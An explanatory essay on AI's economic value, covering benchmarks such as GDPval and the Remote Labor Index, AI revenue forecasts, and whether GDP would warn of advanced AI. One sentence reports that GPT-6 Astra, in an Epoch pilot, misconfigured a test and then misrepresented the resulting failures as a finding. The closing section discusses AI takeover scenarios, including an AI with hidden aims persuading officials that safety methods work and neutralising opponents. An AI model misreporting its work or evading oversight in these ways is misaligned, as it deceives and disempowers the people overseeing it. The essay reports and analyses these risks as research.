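The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks talk of slow diffusion is "cope" that mostly hides weaknesses in the models (Patel, 2025, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*). Firms hire people all the time, although hiring is slow and employers can't easily tell good candidates from bad ones. He argues that an AI worker should be easier to take on. It could read a company's files in minutes and share what it learned with every copy of itself, and an employer that had tested one copy could trust the others. Patel also borrows an argument from the AI safety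 researcher Steven Byrnes, who notes that skilled, enterprising immigrants fit into an economy immediately. If models were as capable as such people, firms would find work for them just as quickly.

Patel thinks the main missing ability is learning on the job. He describes a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looks like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model for that would be easy. But the biologist's job contains hundreds of small judgements that differ between laboratories and from day to day, and nobody will build a training programme for each. Patel (2025) had already argued in June of that year that large companies were slow to adopt AI because of such gaps, not because of stodgy managers.

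Patel offers as evidence that the AI labs' revenue is four orders of magnitude smaller than the tens of trillions of dollars knowledge workers earn each year. That overstated the gap. In his interview with Amodei, he put the world's wages at more than $50 trillion, about 1,700 times the $30 billion combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the start of 2026. By late 2026 the ratio had fallen to about 380. The gap is still huge, but it shrank more than fourfold in under a year. That is faster than one would expect if the missing abilities were 5 to 10 years away, which is Patel's estimate for human-level learning on the job.

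#### Amodei's reply

When Patel repeated the argument in the interview, Amodei answered with the example of Claude Code. It is easy to set up, and a programmer at a bank could benefit from it as much as one at a start-up. But large companies adopt it months later than start-ups because they have to complete legal, security and compliance checks, justify the cost, and plan a rollout to perhaps 3,000 developers. Both kinds of firm can buy the same model for the same kind of work, so gaps in the model's abilities can't easily explain the delay.

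Amodei has an interest in presenting slow sales as temporary, but he accepts part of Patel's case, agreeing that today's models are not close to replacing human workers in general. He thinks that even if AI reached that level, trillions of dollars of revenue might take another one to five years, though he doubts it would take five. Patel accepts that diffusion causes a slight slowdown.

The comparison with new employees works best for an AI that could take over a whole job. A company barely has to reorganise to replace one accountant with another. Most current AI does only parts of jobs, so the company has to decide how to divide the work and who is responsible for errors. This takes time, but it is necessary only because the AI can't do the rest of the job. A more capable model might therefore shorten the organisational lag too.

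Some delays would remain even then. A brilliant immigrant scientist also has to wait for a clinical trial to finish, but gets paid in the meantime. This suggests that the two sides are partly talking about different measures. Patel's argument is about what firms would pay for AI labour, which could rise quickly. Kapoor and colleagues are concerned with effects on society, such as approved drugs, which could still come much later.

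#### What evidence would settle it?

Researchers could test what mainly limits firms' use of AI by following firms that keep using the same model. If the main limit is organisational change, use should keep growing for a year or more as the firms reorganise. If it is the model's missing abilities, use should level off within weeks or months and rise again only when the firms get a better model.

This is difficult in practice because users rarely stay with an old model. a16z's *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect* reports that about 40 percent of those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet at its launch in May 2025 were still using it by the fourth month. It also reports that people who started in the autumn left faster, which the venture capital firm attributes to other models having caught up by then. When people leave for a better model, the fall in use doesn't show whether they had run out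 of things to do with the old one.

The Cursor study has a similar problem, because a better model could have caused some of the growth it found in complex requests. Most of that growth occurred in the final weeks of the study, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, close to the start of those weeks. The delay before developers took on harder tasks may therefore not be entirely a lag in learning.

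Firms that run an open model on their own computers would make a cleaner test, as would firms in regulated industries that must approve each new version. Researchers could also compare new firms with old ones. A start-up has no old procedures to replace, so if start-ups also can't get AI to do a job, slow organisations aren't the reason. In one small example, Patel has tried for years to build AI tools for his podcast, for tasks such as choosing the best clips from a transcript. Models do the job at about seven out of ten, but he still hires people because he can't teach a model to improve as he would an employee.

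So far, the evidence points to different causes for different kinds of work. Before November 2025, unreliability was probably the main limit on the use of coding agents, since Claude Code was already available and use surged once the models improved. The later gap between start-ups and large companies seems to have organisational causes. For most other office work, either unreliability or organisational obstacles could explain why Claude users who don't code spend little. When Kapoor and colleagues first tested frontier agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the agents wrote, so even they attribute part of the delay to what the models can't yet do.

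## Can a model's economic value be estimated before it is deployed?

Revenue and productivity figures are available only after firms have bought a model and found a use for it. To estimate value sooner, researchers give models tasks that clients or employers already pay people to do, and check whether the results are good enough. Each task has a price or wage, so researchers can also convert the scores into dollars.

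### SWE-Lancer

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark OpenAI released in early 2025, uses more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork that paid over $1 million in total. The survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes its coding and managerial tasks. The coding tasks range from small bug fixes to features worth $32,000, and the model's code has to pass tests that experienced engineers checked three times. In the managerial tasks, the model picks the best of several technical proposals and passes if the original manager chose the same one.

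Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, passed 26.2 percent of the coding tasks and 44.9 percent of the managerial ones. It earned about $403,000 by the test's accounting.

Clients usually pay more for harder work, so real prices give hard jobs more weight. But they make the total depend on a few large jobs, since one $32,000 feature counts as much as 320 bug fixes at $100 each. The managerial tasks probably inflate the models' totals, because a model that guessed among four proposals would be right a quarter of the time and would still be credited with earnings for those guesses.

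### GDPval

OpenAI's next test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covered far more professions. It included 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP. These occupations had the highest total earnings in their sector among those done mainly on computers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built 1,320 tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished deliverable such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck.

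Another expert from the same occupation compares the model's deliverable with the professional's, without being told which is which, and decides which is better. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. A model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. In the first round, on 220 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about 39 percent and its older GPT-4o about 12 percent. It is somewhat reassuring that a competitor's model came first in OpenAI's own test.

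In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached 70.9 percent and its Pro version 74.1 percent, according to Towards AI's *TAI #183*. Testers have also used the tasks to compare models with each other. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, found in September that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task and Claude Fable 5.1 took 60. Such comparisons can continue long after all the models beat the professionals, but a win over another model is harder to convert into money because there is no wage to value it by.

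### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests whether AI can deliver whole freelance projects. It uses 240 of them, including architectural drawings, animated videos, games and data analysis. Professionals took 29 hours on average to complete one and charged about $630.

Three people compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. At launch the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5 percent. It earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 percent, so it mostly completed cheaper projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 46 percent of the AI deliverables and missing parts in 36 percent. One agent submitted an eight-second video when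 the client had asked for an eight-minute one.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because two people who each rejected 97 percent of the work at random would agree just as often. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI deliverables become more complex.

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the top score later rose from 4.2 percent for Opus 4.6 to 16.1 percent for Claude Fable 5. It also reports 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5.

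### Why the scores differ so much

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, both published in October 2025, tested GPT-5. The model matched or beat human professionals on 39 percent of GDPval's tasks but only 1.7 percent of the index's projects.

Stricter grading probably isn't the main explanation. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's. The experts rated about 29 percent of these as bad or catastrophic, and the rest as acceptable or better than the professional's. Since GPT-5 lost about 61 percent of its comparisons, only about 18 percent of all its deliverables were unfit for use. If GDPval had measured whether a client could use the work, GPT-5 would have scored higher, perhaps around 80 percent.

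The work differs much more. Many of the index's projects involve design, video or 3D models, and agents often failed to notice and fix their mistakes. Agents did better at writing reports and coding simple data visualisations, which are closer to GDPval's tasks.

The index's projects are also longer than the GDPval tasks that OpenAI graded. Half took a professional more than 11.5 hours, compared with 5 hours for the GDPval tasks. Length matters because one bad part can ruin a project. Suppose a model gets each part of a job right 83 percent of the time, independently of the others. It completes 47 percent of four-part tasks but only 2.4 percent of twenty-part projects. If its reliability rises to 91 percent per part, it completes 69 percent of the short tasks and 15 percent of the long projects.

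These results are close to the real scores only because the example uses convenient numbers of parts. Still, they show how the same models could do well on one test and almost completely fail the other, and how a modest gain in reliability could raise the automation rate sixfold.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Freelance projects with a full brief and all the necessary files are better defined than most office work. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 shorter instructions that left out details such as where to find data, its results got worse. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that benchmarks favour clean, well-defined tasks because such tasks are easier to grade. It notes that GPT-5.2 had matched professionals on GDPval while AI's economic effects remained muted.

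Epoch AI therefore began testing models on work its staff do. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each model got about the same background information as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had one attempt at each task and no human help.

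Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. But a manager would have rejected every deliverable or sent it back for revision, so the score doesn't mean the models could take over 65 percent of the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

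*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a further round from November. None of the six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and Fable 5.2 had just set a record on it, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). A model can therefore lead on general benchmarks and still fall short of one small employer's standard.

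The test covers a single organisation and few tasks, and its scores can also understate progress. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing the easiest tasks, scores can stay low while models take over more of the work.

### Turning a score into money

Patwardhan and colleagues provide a way to convert GDPval scores into money. A professional lets the model try a task once, reviews the result, and does the task from scratch if it isn't good enough. If w is the model's score, then

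expected cost = model's cost + review cost + (1 − w) × professional's cost

A professional's work costs $361 per task on average, at the median wage for the occupation. Reviewing GPT-5's output takes 109 minutes and costs $86, and running GPT-5 costs about 76 cents. GPT-5 scores 39 percent, so the professional has to redo the other 61 percent of tasks, and the expected cost per task is 0.76 + 86 + 0.61 × 361 = $307. This saves $54, or 15 percent. Ignoring review and failures would have made GPT-5 look 474 times cheaper than a professional.

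The table applies the same formula to other models and assumes that GPT-5.2 costs as much to run as GPT-5:

| Model | Score | Expected cost per task | Saving per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $402 | −$41 |
| o3 | 35.2% | $321 | $40 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | $307 | $54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | $192 | $169 |

The reviews cost more than the model saves if its score is below about 24 percent. Above that score, savings grow faster in percentage terms than the score. For example, GPT-5.2's score is less than twice GPT-5's, but its saving is three times as large.

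Workers in GDPval's 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year. If GPT-5.2 cut the cost of all their work by the same 47 percent, it would save $1.4 trillion a year, more than ten times the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026. That is far too high an estimate of the model's value, because the calculation makes several generous assumptions.

The estimate assumes that the tasks represent the whole job, but GDPval leaves out physical work, communication with other people, and tasks that need private data or specialised software. If tasks like GDPval's take up a quarter of working time, the saving falls to $350 billion. Models also win more often on short tasks, so a typical win saves less than $361.

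In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object more generally to choosing tasks by their share of GDP. They argue that AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields and that many tasks already aren't worth the price of the best models. Their test for the research firm SemiAnalysis therefore covers fields such as chip design and cybersecurity, and leaves out government and real estate.

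The estimate also depends on how long reviews take. If they took twice as long, using GPT-5 would lose $32 per task instead of saving $54. But the formula leaves out the time firms spend checking human work, so it may overstate the added cost of reviewing the model's work.

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) leaves out human review. It credits a model with the full cost of the professional's work whenever the model's output is judged at least as good as the professional's, and subtracts only the cost of running the model. By this method, the open model GLM 5.2 produces about $72 of net value per task. A review at GDPval's average cost of $86 would exceed that value, though the two studies weight the tasks differently.

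Zeinali and colleagues also compared GLM 5.2 with professionals who used AI. These professionals worked about 23 percent faster, and the model matched or beat them half as often. Its net value fell by 70 percent, to roughly $22 per task. The value of replacing professionals with a model working alone can therefore shrink as more of them use AI.

The formula leaves out the cost of errors that a reviewer misses. About 3 percent of GPT-5's losing deliverables, or about 1.8 percent of all its work, were catastrophic, for example because they insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis. If reviewers missed one in ten of these errors, an average loss of about $30,000 for each missed error would cancel the whole saving.

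Finally, the calculation assumes that wages stay the same once a model can do the work. If wages in an occupation halved, both the work and the review would cost half as much. GPT-5.2's saving would then fall from $169 to about $84 per task, even though the model would be just as capable.

Mazeika and colleagues partly avoid this problem with a measure called autoflation, the percentage by which the total cost of the index's projects falls when a buyer uses the cheapest acceptable option for each, human or AI. Autoflation measures progress by how much less buyers pay, but it still keeps freelancers' prices fixed.

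### Closer to capability than to value

All these tests measure capability more than economic value, because a model can score well before anyone has bought it. The dollar amounts only weight each success by what people used to earn for the work. The Remote Labor Index comes closest to measuring value because unacceptable work earns nothing, but its clients are hypothetical, so no one pays for the work.

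Scores on the Remote Labor Index have not moved closely with revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue surged in the first half of 2026, but HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* reported in June that the best agents still completed less than 5 percent of the index's projects. That rate jumped to 16.1 percent in July, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026), but revenue growth slowed after August.

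The mismatch arises partly because customers will pay for a model that needs help, while the index counts only projects that a model can finish alone. The index also leaves out back-end software development, which is hard to judge on its web-based platform, even though coding drove much of the revenue growth.

GDPval fits the revenue figures better. Its best published score rose from 48 to 74 percent between October and December 2025, shortly before revenue grew fastest. This is weak evidence, because it is a single coincidence between two rising series and coding agents improved in the same months. Still, it makes sense for GDPval to give the earlier signal, because professionals who check a model's work can profit from using it even if it often fails.

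## How well can AI revenue be forecast, and what does its trend predict?

Benchmarks such as GDPval estimate what a model's work could be worth, while revenue forecasters try to predict what customers will pay. Some forecasters also use the revenue trend to estimate when AI will be able to do most human work. The best-documented test of revenue forecasts is a survey by AI Digest (2025), a website about AI progress. Between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, it asked 421 people to predict, among other things, five benchmark scores and the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025.

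### The 2025 forecasts

Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the outcomes:

| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
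| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined run rate | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |

AI revenue was 1.9 times the median forecast, even though half of the respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

The benchmark forecasts were better, but not by as much as the table suggests. A percentage score can't exceed 100, which limits the possible error. Forecasters expected 38 percent of Cybench tasks to remain unsolved, and the true figure was 18 percent, so that forecast was also off by a factor of two. The FrontierMath forecast benefited from OpenAI's announcement, partway through the survey, that its o3 model had scored 24 percent. That score was already higher than the median prediction for the end of 2025 among people who responded before the announcement.

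Confusion between the run rate and full-year revenue probably explains little of the revenue error. The $16 billion forecast was close to the three companies' total 2025 revenue of about $17 billion, but of the 33 respondents who explained their answers, nine clearly meant the run rate and only two meant the full year. The survey's starting figures were also run rates, so anyone who multiplied them by a growth factor got a run rate, whatever they had in mind. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, did misread the question and forecast $17 billion, but concludes in Planned Obsolescence that this made no difference because the forecast came from multiplying the starting figure.

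The starting figure was out of date. It combined OpenAI's $3.6 billion from August 2024 with a projected $1 billion for Anthropic and $100 million for xAI. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic together were already at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. The old starting figure made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.36, and underestimating growth made it too low by a further factor of 1.40, so each explains about half of the error in proportional terms.

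Epoch AI attributes the forecasting error more to underestimated growth than to an incorrect starting figure. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold.

The survey included a better clue for respondents, which was that OpenAI expected to book $11.6 billion of revenue in 2025. If OpenAI's run rate only doubled over the year, at a steady pace, it would have to reach about $16 billion by the end of the year to produce that much revenue. This equals the median forecast for all three companies combined.

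### Did anyone do better?

The forecasting platform Metaculus asked the same question in *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024), which shows an estimate of $29.8 billion from 13 forecasters. They could revise their answers until the last day of 2025, so the estimate probably reflects revenue that journalists had already reported.

The labs should have an advantage in forecasting their own revenue, because they know their contracts and planned releases. OpenAI's forecast of $11.6 billion looks accurate, since subtracting Anthropic's $4.6 billion from the $17 billion total leaves about $12 billion for OpenAI and the much smaller xAI. Anthropic was far too cautious. Its "base case" for 2025 was $2 billion, according to Palazzolo and Efrati in *It's Time to Take Anthropic and OpenAI's Wild Revenue Projections Seriously*, but it booked more than twice that.

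Anthropic also beat its projections in 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026) reports that the company told investors its run rate would exceed $50 billion by the end of July. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* reports a July figure of more than $65 billion. But Anthropic had already reached $47 billion in May, so $50 billion was an easy target. OpenAI's quarterly performance, by contrast, was recently nearly 20 percent below internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

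In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that Anthropic's revenue would quite likely pass OpenAI's within a year. Anthropic's run rate was then about $9 billion and OpenAI's about $21 billion. His prediction had come true by October, when Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion and OpenAI's was $50 billion, or roughly $70 billion under Anthropic's accounting method.

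### Forecasts for December 2026

Cotra's median forecast for the three companies' combined run rate in December 2026 was $110 billion, with a 20 percent chance of less than $60 billion and a 20 percent chance of more than $300 billion. The latest figures for OpenAI and Anthropic total $131 billion, and xAI's run rate was below $1 billion when last reported. Unless revenue drops sharply in December, the outcome will be about a fifth above the median and well between those two bounds.

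The forecast may have been close partly by accident. Cotra describes $110 billion as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is 3.6 times the $30.5 billion of December 2025. A fivefold increase would have given a forecast of about $152 billion, which is about as far above the current figure as $110 billion is below it.

The result also depends on the accounting method. With OpenAI's gross figure of about $70 billion, the combined total would be about $151 billion. Forecasting questions about "reported revenue" should therefore specify the method.

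Forecasts of AI revenue can be badly wrong even a few months ahead. In August, extending the two large labs' 7.5-fold annual growth from $105 billion would have given about $205 billion for the end of December, more than 1.5 times the latest total. The 2025 survey's forecast for a year ahead was too low by nearly a factor of two. Since forecasts can miss by this much in either direction, a range as wide as Cotra's is reasonable.

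### Using revenue to date very advanced AI

Some forecasters extend the trend much further. The idea is that if AI companies' revenue approached the size of the world economy, AI would have to be doing most of the world's valuable work. If revenue starts at R and multiplies by g every year, the time until it reaches a threshold T is

years = ln(T / R) / ln g

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes a calculation of this kind. It starts with $20 billion of revenue in late 2025, growing 4.1-fold a year, and sets the threshold at $100 trillion. That is a 5,000-fold increase, which would take ln 5,000 / ln 4.1 = 8.52 / 1.41, or about 6.0 years. Revenue would reach the threshold around the end of 2031.

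The starting figure was again too low, since OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $30 billion by the end of 2025. Correcting it brings the date forward by only three or four months. The growth rate matters much more:

| Annual growth | $100 trillion, starting from $20bn at the end of 2025 | $100 trillion, starting from $131bn at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2047 | 2043 |
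| 2-fold | 2038 | 2036 |
| 3-fold | 2033 | 2032 |
| 4.1-fold | End of 2031 | 2031 |
| 7.5-fold | 2030 | 2030 |

All of these rates are constant, which is unrealistic. You and Bye describe a more ordinary path, in which annual growth slows from threefold to twofold, then to 50 percent and finally to 20 or 30 percent. Starting from $131 billion, one year at each of the first three rates would bring revenue to about $1.2 trillion in late 2029. If it then grew 25 percent a year, it would reach $100 trillion around 2050. AI would still be an enormous industry, but the method would give a date for very advanced AI almost two decades later than it does under constant tripling.

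The AI Futures Project gives this method some weight but not much. Every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off, though the group thinks AI could be an exception because in principle it can do any kind of work. Revenue trends also change often, so the group prefers to forecast what drives them. Nobody knows how much revenue would indicate human-level AI. Lowering the threshold from $100 trillion to $10 trillion brings the date forward by 1.6 years if revenue grows 4.1-fold a year, and by 3.3 years if it doubles each year.

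A more cautious argument by You and Bye uses similar arithmetic. If revenue keeps tripling every year from about $100 billion, it will reach roughly the size of the current world economy in six years, so either growth slows before then or AI reshapes the economy. They treat each additional year of tripling as important evidence about which will happen, though they don't consider six more years of it a reasonable forecast.

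The two outcomes can also happen together, because falling prices could slow revenue growth while AI does more and more of the world's work.

### From revenue to automated coding

In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project published a model that links revenue to capability instead of to the calendar. Its milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model measures progress on Epoch AI's capability index. Revenue at the leading company has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index:

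revenue = current revenue × 10^(points gained / 15)

The index has recently risen by about 15 points a year, so the formula implies tenfold growth a year. If progress slowed to 10 points a year, the formula would imply about 4.6-fold growth. The forecasters extend the curve and guess how much revenue the leading company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. This lets them account for a slowdown in data-centre construction or for AI that speeds up AI research, either of which would change how quickly the index rises.

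The past data can't show that capability caused the growth, because revenue that grows exponentially will fit a steadily rising index well even if much of the growth comes from diffusion. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its formula leaves out profit margins and the share of computing power that companies use to serve customers. It also expects growth to slow, so it assumes that revenue will grow five- to sevenfold a year rather than tenfold. If the index rises 15 points a year, a tenfold rise in revenue would then take roughly 18 to 21 points of progress.

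That assumption still looks high. Anthropic's run rate grew from about $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October, a pace of 2.4-fold a year. Growth in October alone was faster, nearly fivefold a year, but one month is weak evidence.

The forecasters also estimated the Automated Coder's arrival from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete and from how much AI speeds up programmers. All three methods gave similar dates, which they found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the parameters for all three, and say they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They give the most weight to the speed-up of programmers, because it is easier to estimate how large that speed-up would be with the Automated Coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved one author's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028,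 and the forecasts made in mid-2026 gave only slightly earlier dates.

### Can anyone see the ceiling coming?

Anthropic warns in its filing that growth in its run rate will slow, possibly sharply, according to Ehsan. Companies list such risks in a prospectus as a matter of course, so the warning says little about timing. An S-curve seems to offer a way to estimate it. On the most common kind, the logistic curve, growth slows in proportion to how much of the market is already taken:

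ln g = k × (1 − R / K)

Here g is the current annual growth factor, R is current revenue, K is the ceiling, and k is the logarithm of the initial growth factor. If the two labs' combined revenue initially grew 4.1-fold a year, its slower pace since August, 1.9- to 2.4-fold a year, would put the ceiling at about $240 billion to $345 billion a year.

This method would have failed badly in 2024. OpenAI's growth had slowed from about tenfold in 2023 to threefold in 2024, and its run rate in June 2024 was $3.4 billion. From these figures, the formula gives a ceiling of about $6.5 billion, but OpenAI's run rate reached $13 billion by August 2025 and is now about $50 billion, because better models opened new markets.

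Supporters of stacked S-curves can explain this by adding a curve for each new market. But they can do that after any outcome, so the theory predicts little unless someone says in advance which ability will open the next market and how large that market is.

AI is far from saturating the market for all human work, since the world's wages are about 380 times the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Saturation could happen much sooner among existing customers, because 1 percent of the businesses in Ramp's data account for 80 percent of what those businesses pay the two labs. If that 1 percent run out of profitable uses for current models, revenue growth could slow before most other businesses have started spending much on AI.

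### Computing limits and the feedback loop

Computing power is a stronger reason to expect slower growth. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and related infrastructure, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes. In the second quarter of 2026, it earned $2.08 of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing. At that ratio, $451.6 billion of computing would support about $940 billion of revenue by the end of 2030. Revenue could then grow only about 50 percent a year from its run rate of $81 billion.

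If Anthropic's run rate tripled every year instead, the company would take in about $7 trillion over the same period. To do that, it would need to buy more than seven times as much computing as it has committed to, earn more than seven times as much revenue per dollar of computing, or combine smaller increases in both. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more computing than it has contracted, and the company's revenue per dollar of computing more than doubled in the first half of 2026. But suppliers also have to build the chips, data centres and power plants, and the AI Futures Project lists chip production, investment and energy among the limits that could soon slow AI progress.

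The main argument against a slowdown is that revenue pays for the computing power that makes the next models better. How long this feedback can sustain growth depends on how much the extra computing improves capability. In the AI Futures Project's model, each tenfold increase in training computation adds a fixed number of points to the capability index. Suppose that number is 10 and a lab's computing grows in proportion to its revenue. A tenfold rise in revenue then adds 10 points, which raise revenue another 4.6-fold by the formula above. The next rounds raise it 2.8-fold and then 2.0-fold, so the effect shrinks. If tenfold more computing added 15 points or more, each round would be at least as large as the one before, and growth would continue until something else limited it.

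Better algorithms can raise capability scores without more computing, and AI that does research could speed up those improvements. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that its models will increasingly improve their successors, and thinks the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. If it succeeds, past revenue growth could become a poor guide to future capability, because capability would depend less on how much computing revenue can buy.

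The feedback can also work in reverse, because a lab that earns less can afford less computing for its next models. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's account, so a few weak months need not change its plans. OpenAI depends more on investors. If its revenue stays flat and they become less willing to fund it, it will have to train its next models with less computing power than planned.

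## Would GDP register very advanced AI in time?

Some forecasters watch economic growth instead of revenue. They reason that if AI could do most human work, the world economy should grow much faster than its usual 3 percent or so a year. Two influential definitions are based on this idea, and Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) criticised their use of growth.

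The forecaster Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever that was profitable. Ten times today's rate is about 30 percent a year, which would double output in just over two and a half years.

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, describes "takeoff" as AI going from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19 percent a year, so even in a "slow" takeoff the world economy would grow far faster than it has at any time in modern history.

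### What the "if used" clause does

Cotra's condition about profitable use makes her definition a test of capability. Suppose a model could run most offices and factories, but governments let only one firm in a hundred use it. The model would count as transformative even if world growth stayed near 3 percent. Growth of 3 percent therefore wouldn't rule out transformative software, though growth of 30 percent caused by AI would prove that it exists.

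Even with the clause, the test depends partly on economics, because price affects whether a use is profitable. An AI that does brilliant research but costs a hundred times a scientist's salary might have few profitable uses, so it could fail the test despite being extremely capable.

Christiano's definition has no such clause. It concerns what the world actually produces, so statisticians could check it, though only afterwards.

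### Growth and loss of control

Kokotajlo accepts that advanced AI could speed up growth, but he thinks forecasters should care most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. It could come well before any AI takes power, and would probably be a drawn-out period rather than a single day.

Faster growth and loss of control would both be effects of AI capability. They may depend on different abilities, though, and each has its own lag:

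date growth speeds up = date of the abilities that raise growth + time to deploy them

date of no return = date of the dangerous abilities + time for them to take effect

Suppose that in 2030 labs build AI that could transform industry, but firms need five years to build the robots and factories. In 2032 labs build AI that can outmanoeuvre governments, and it takes one year to do so. People lose control in 2033, two years before growth speeds up in 2035. If the robots and factories had taken only two years, growth would have sped up in 2032, a year before the loss of control. Anyone who expects GDP to give a timely warning therefore has to explain why growth would speed up before people lose control.

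Kokotajlo mostly uses his scenarios to explain why humans might lose control to AI before it transforms the economy. Taking over a government may require fewer skills than changing every industry. It may also be worth doing with much more expensive AI. A political faction could be advised by a single AI that costs a million dollars a day, while replacing ordinary workers requires AI that is cheaper than they are. A takeover may also be faster: Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, whereas new products need testing, factories and customers.

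An AI with goals its makers didn't intend might win without conquering anything, by persuading officials that existing safety methods work and that people asking for better ones are paranoid. Many respected humans would probably already be saying this.

Other scenarios depend more on human choices. A company that dismisses the risks could use its own AI to win the argument about them, or AI persuasion could damage public debate so badly that nobody can agree on what to do. Rival governments might keep their best systems off the market. Research might move so fast that labs build several better generations of AI before the first has raised GDP. The version of Kokotajlo's essay on the forum LessWrong, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, adds AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion that regulation could block AI's economic effects until AI is powerful enough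 to get around it.

The number of scenarios doesn't make any of them likely, and Kokotajlo says the arguments aren't conclusive. But they are enough to establish his more modest claim that the order is uncertain.

#### The European conquests

Kokotajlo's historical example is European empire. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. It was already too late for most non-Europeans to reverse this. Yet world output still seemed to follow its ancient trend, and its growth didn't really pick up until around 1850.

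A critic in the comments objected that Europe's growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population, a rough guide to output in that period, grew 0.14 percent a year from 1000 to 1500 and 0.39 percent a year from 1500 to 1700. Kokotajlo replied that the decisive events still came early in the acceleration, but he conceded that the example supported him less than he had thought. He also agreed that GDP in the most advanced countries is a better indicator than world GDP. The objection is a good one, because someone watching only the world total would have missed a change visible in Britain.

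#### How takeoff speed and growth can come apart

In Kokotajlo's view, a slow takeoff is one that gives people a chance to respond. Before the point of no return, there would be smaller failures to learn from, widespread concern about the risks, and several competing projects with different kinds of AI, and the world would already look strange. He describes two cases in which Christiano's definition gives the opposite result.

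In the first case, new technology takes years to spread. Weaker AI makes a lot of money, people worry, and there are plenty of warnings. Then an AI with hidden aims neutralises its opponents before the earlier inventions have reached most of the economy. GDP growth finally jumps from 3 percent to 300 percent a year, so the takeoff counts as fast by the GDP test even though people had time to react.

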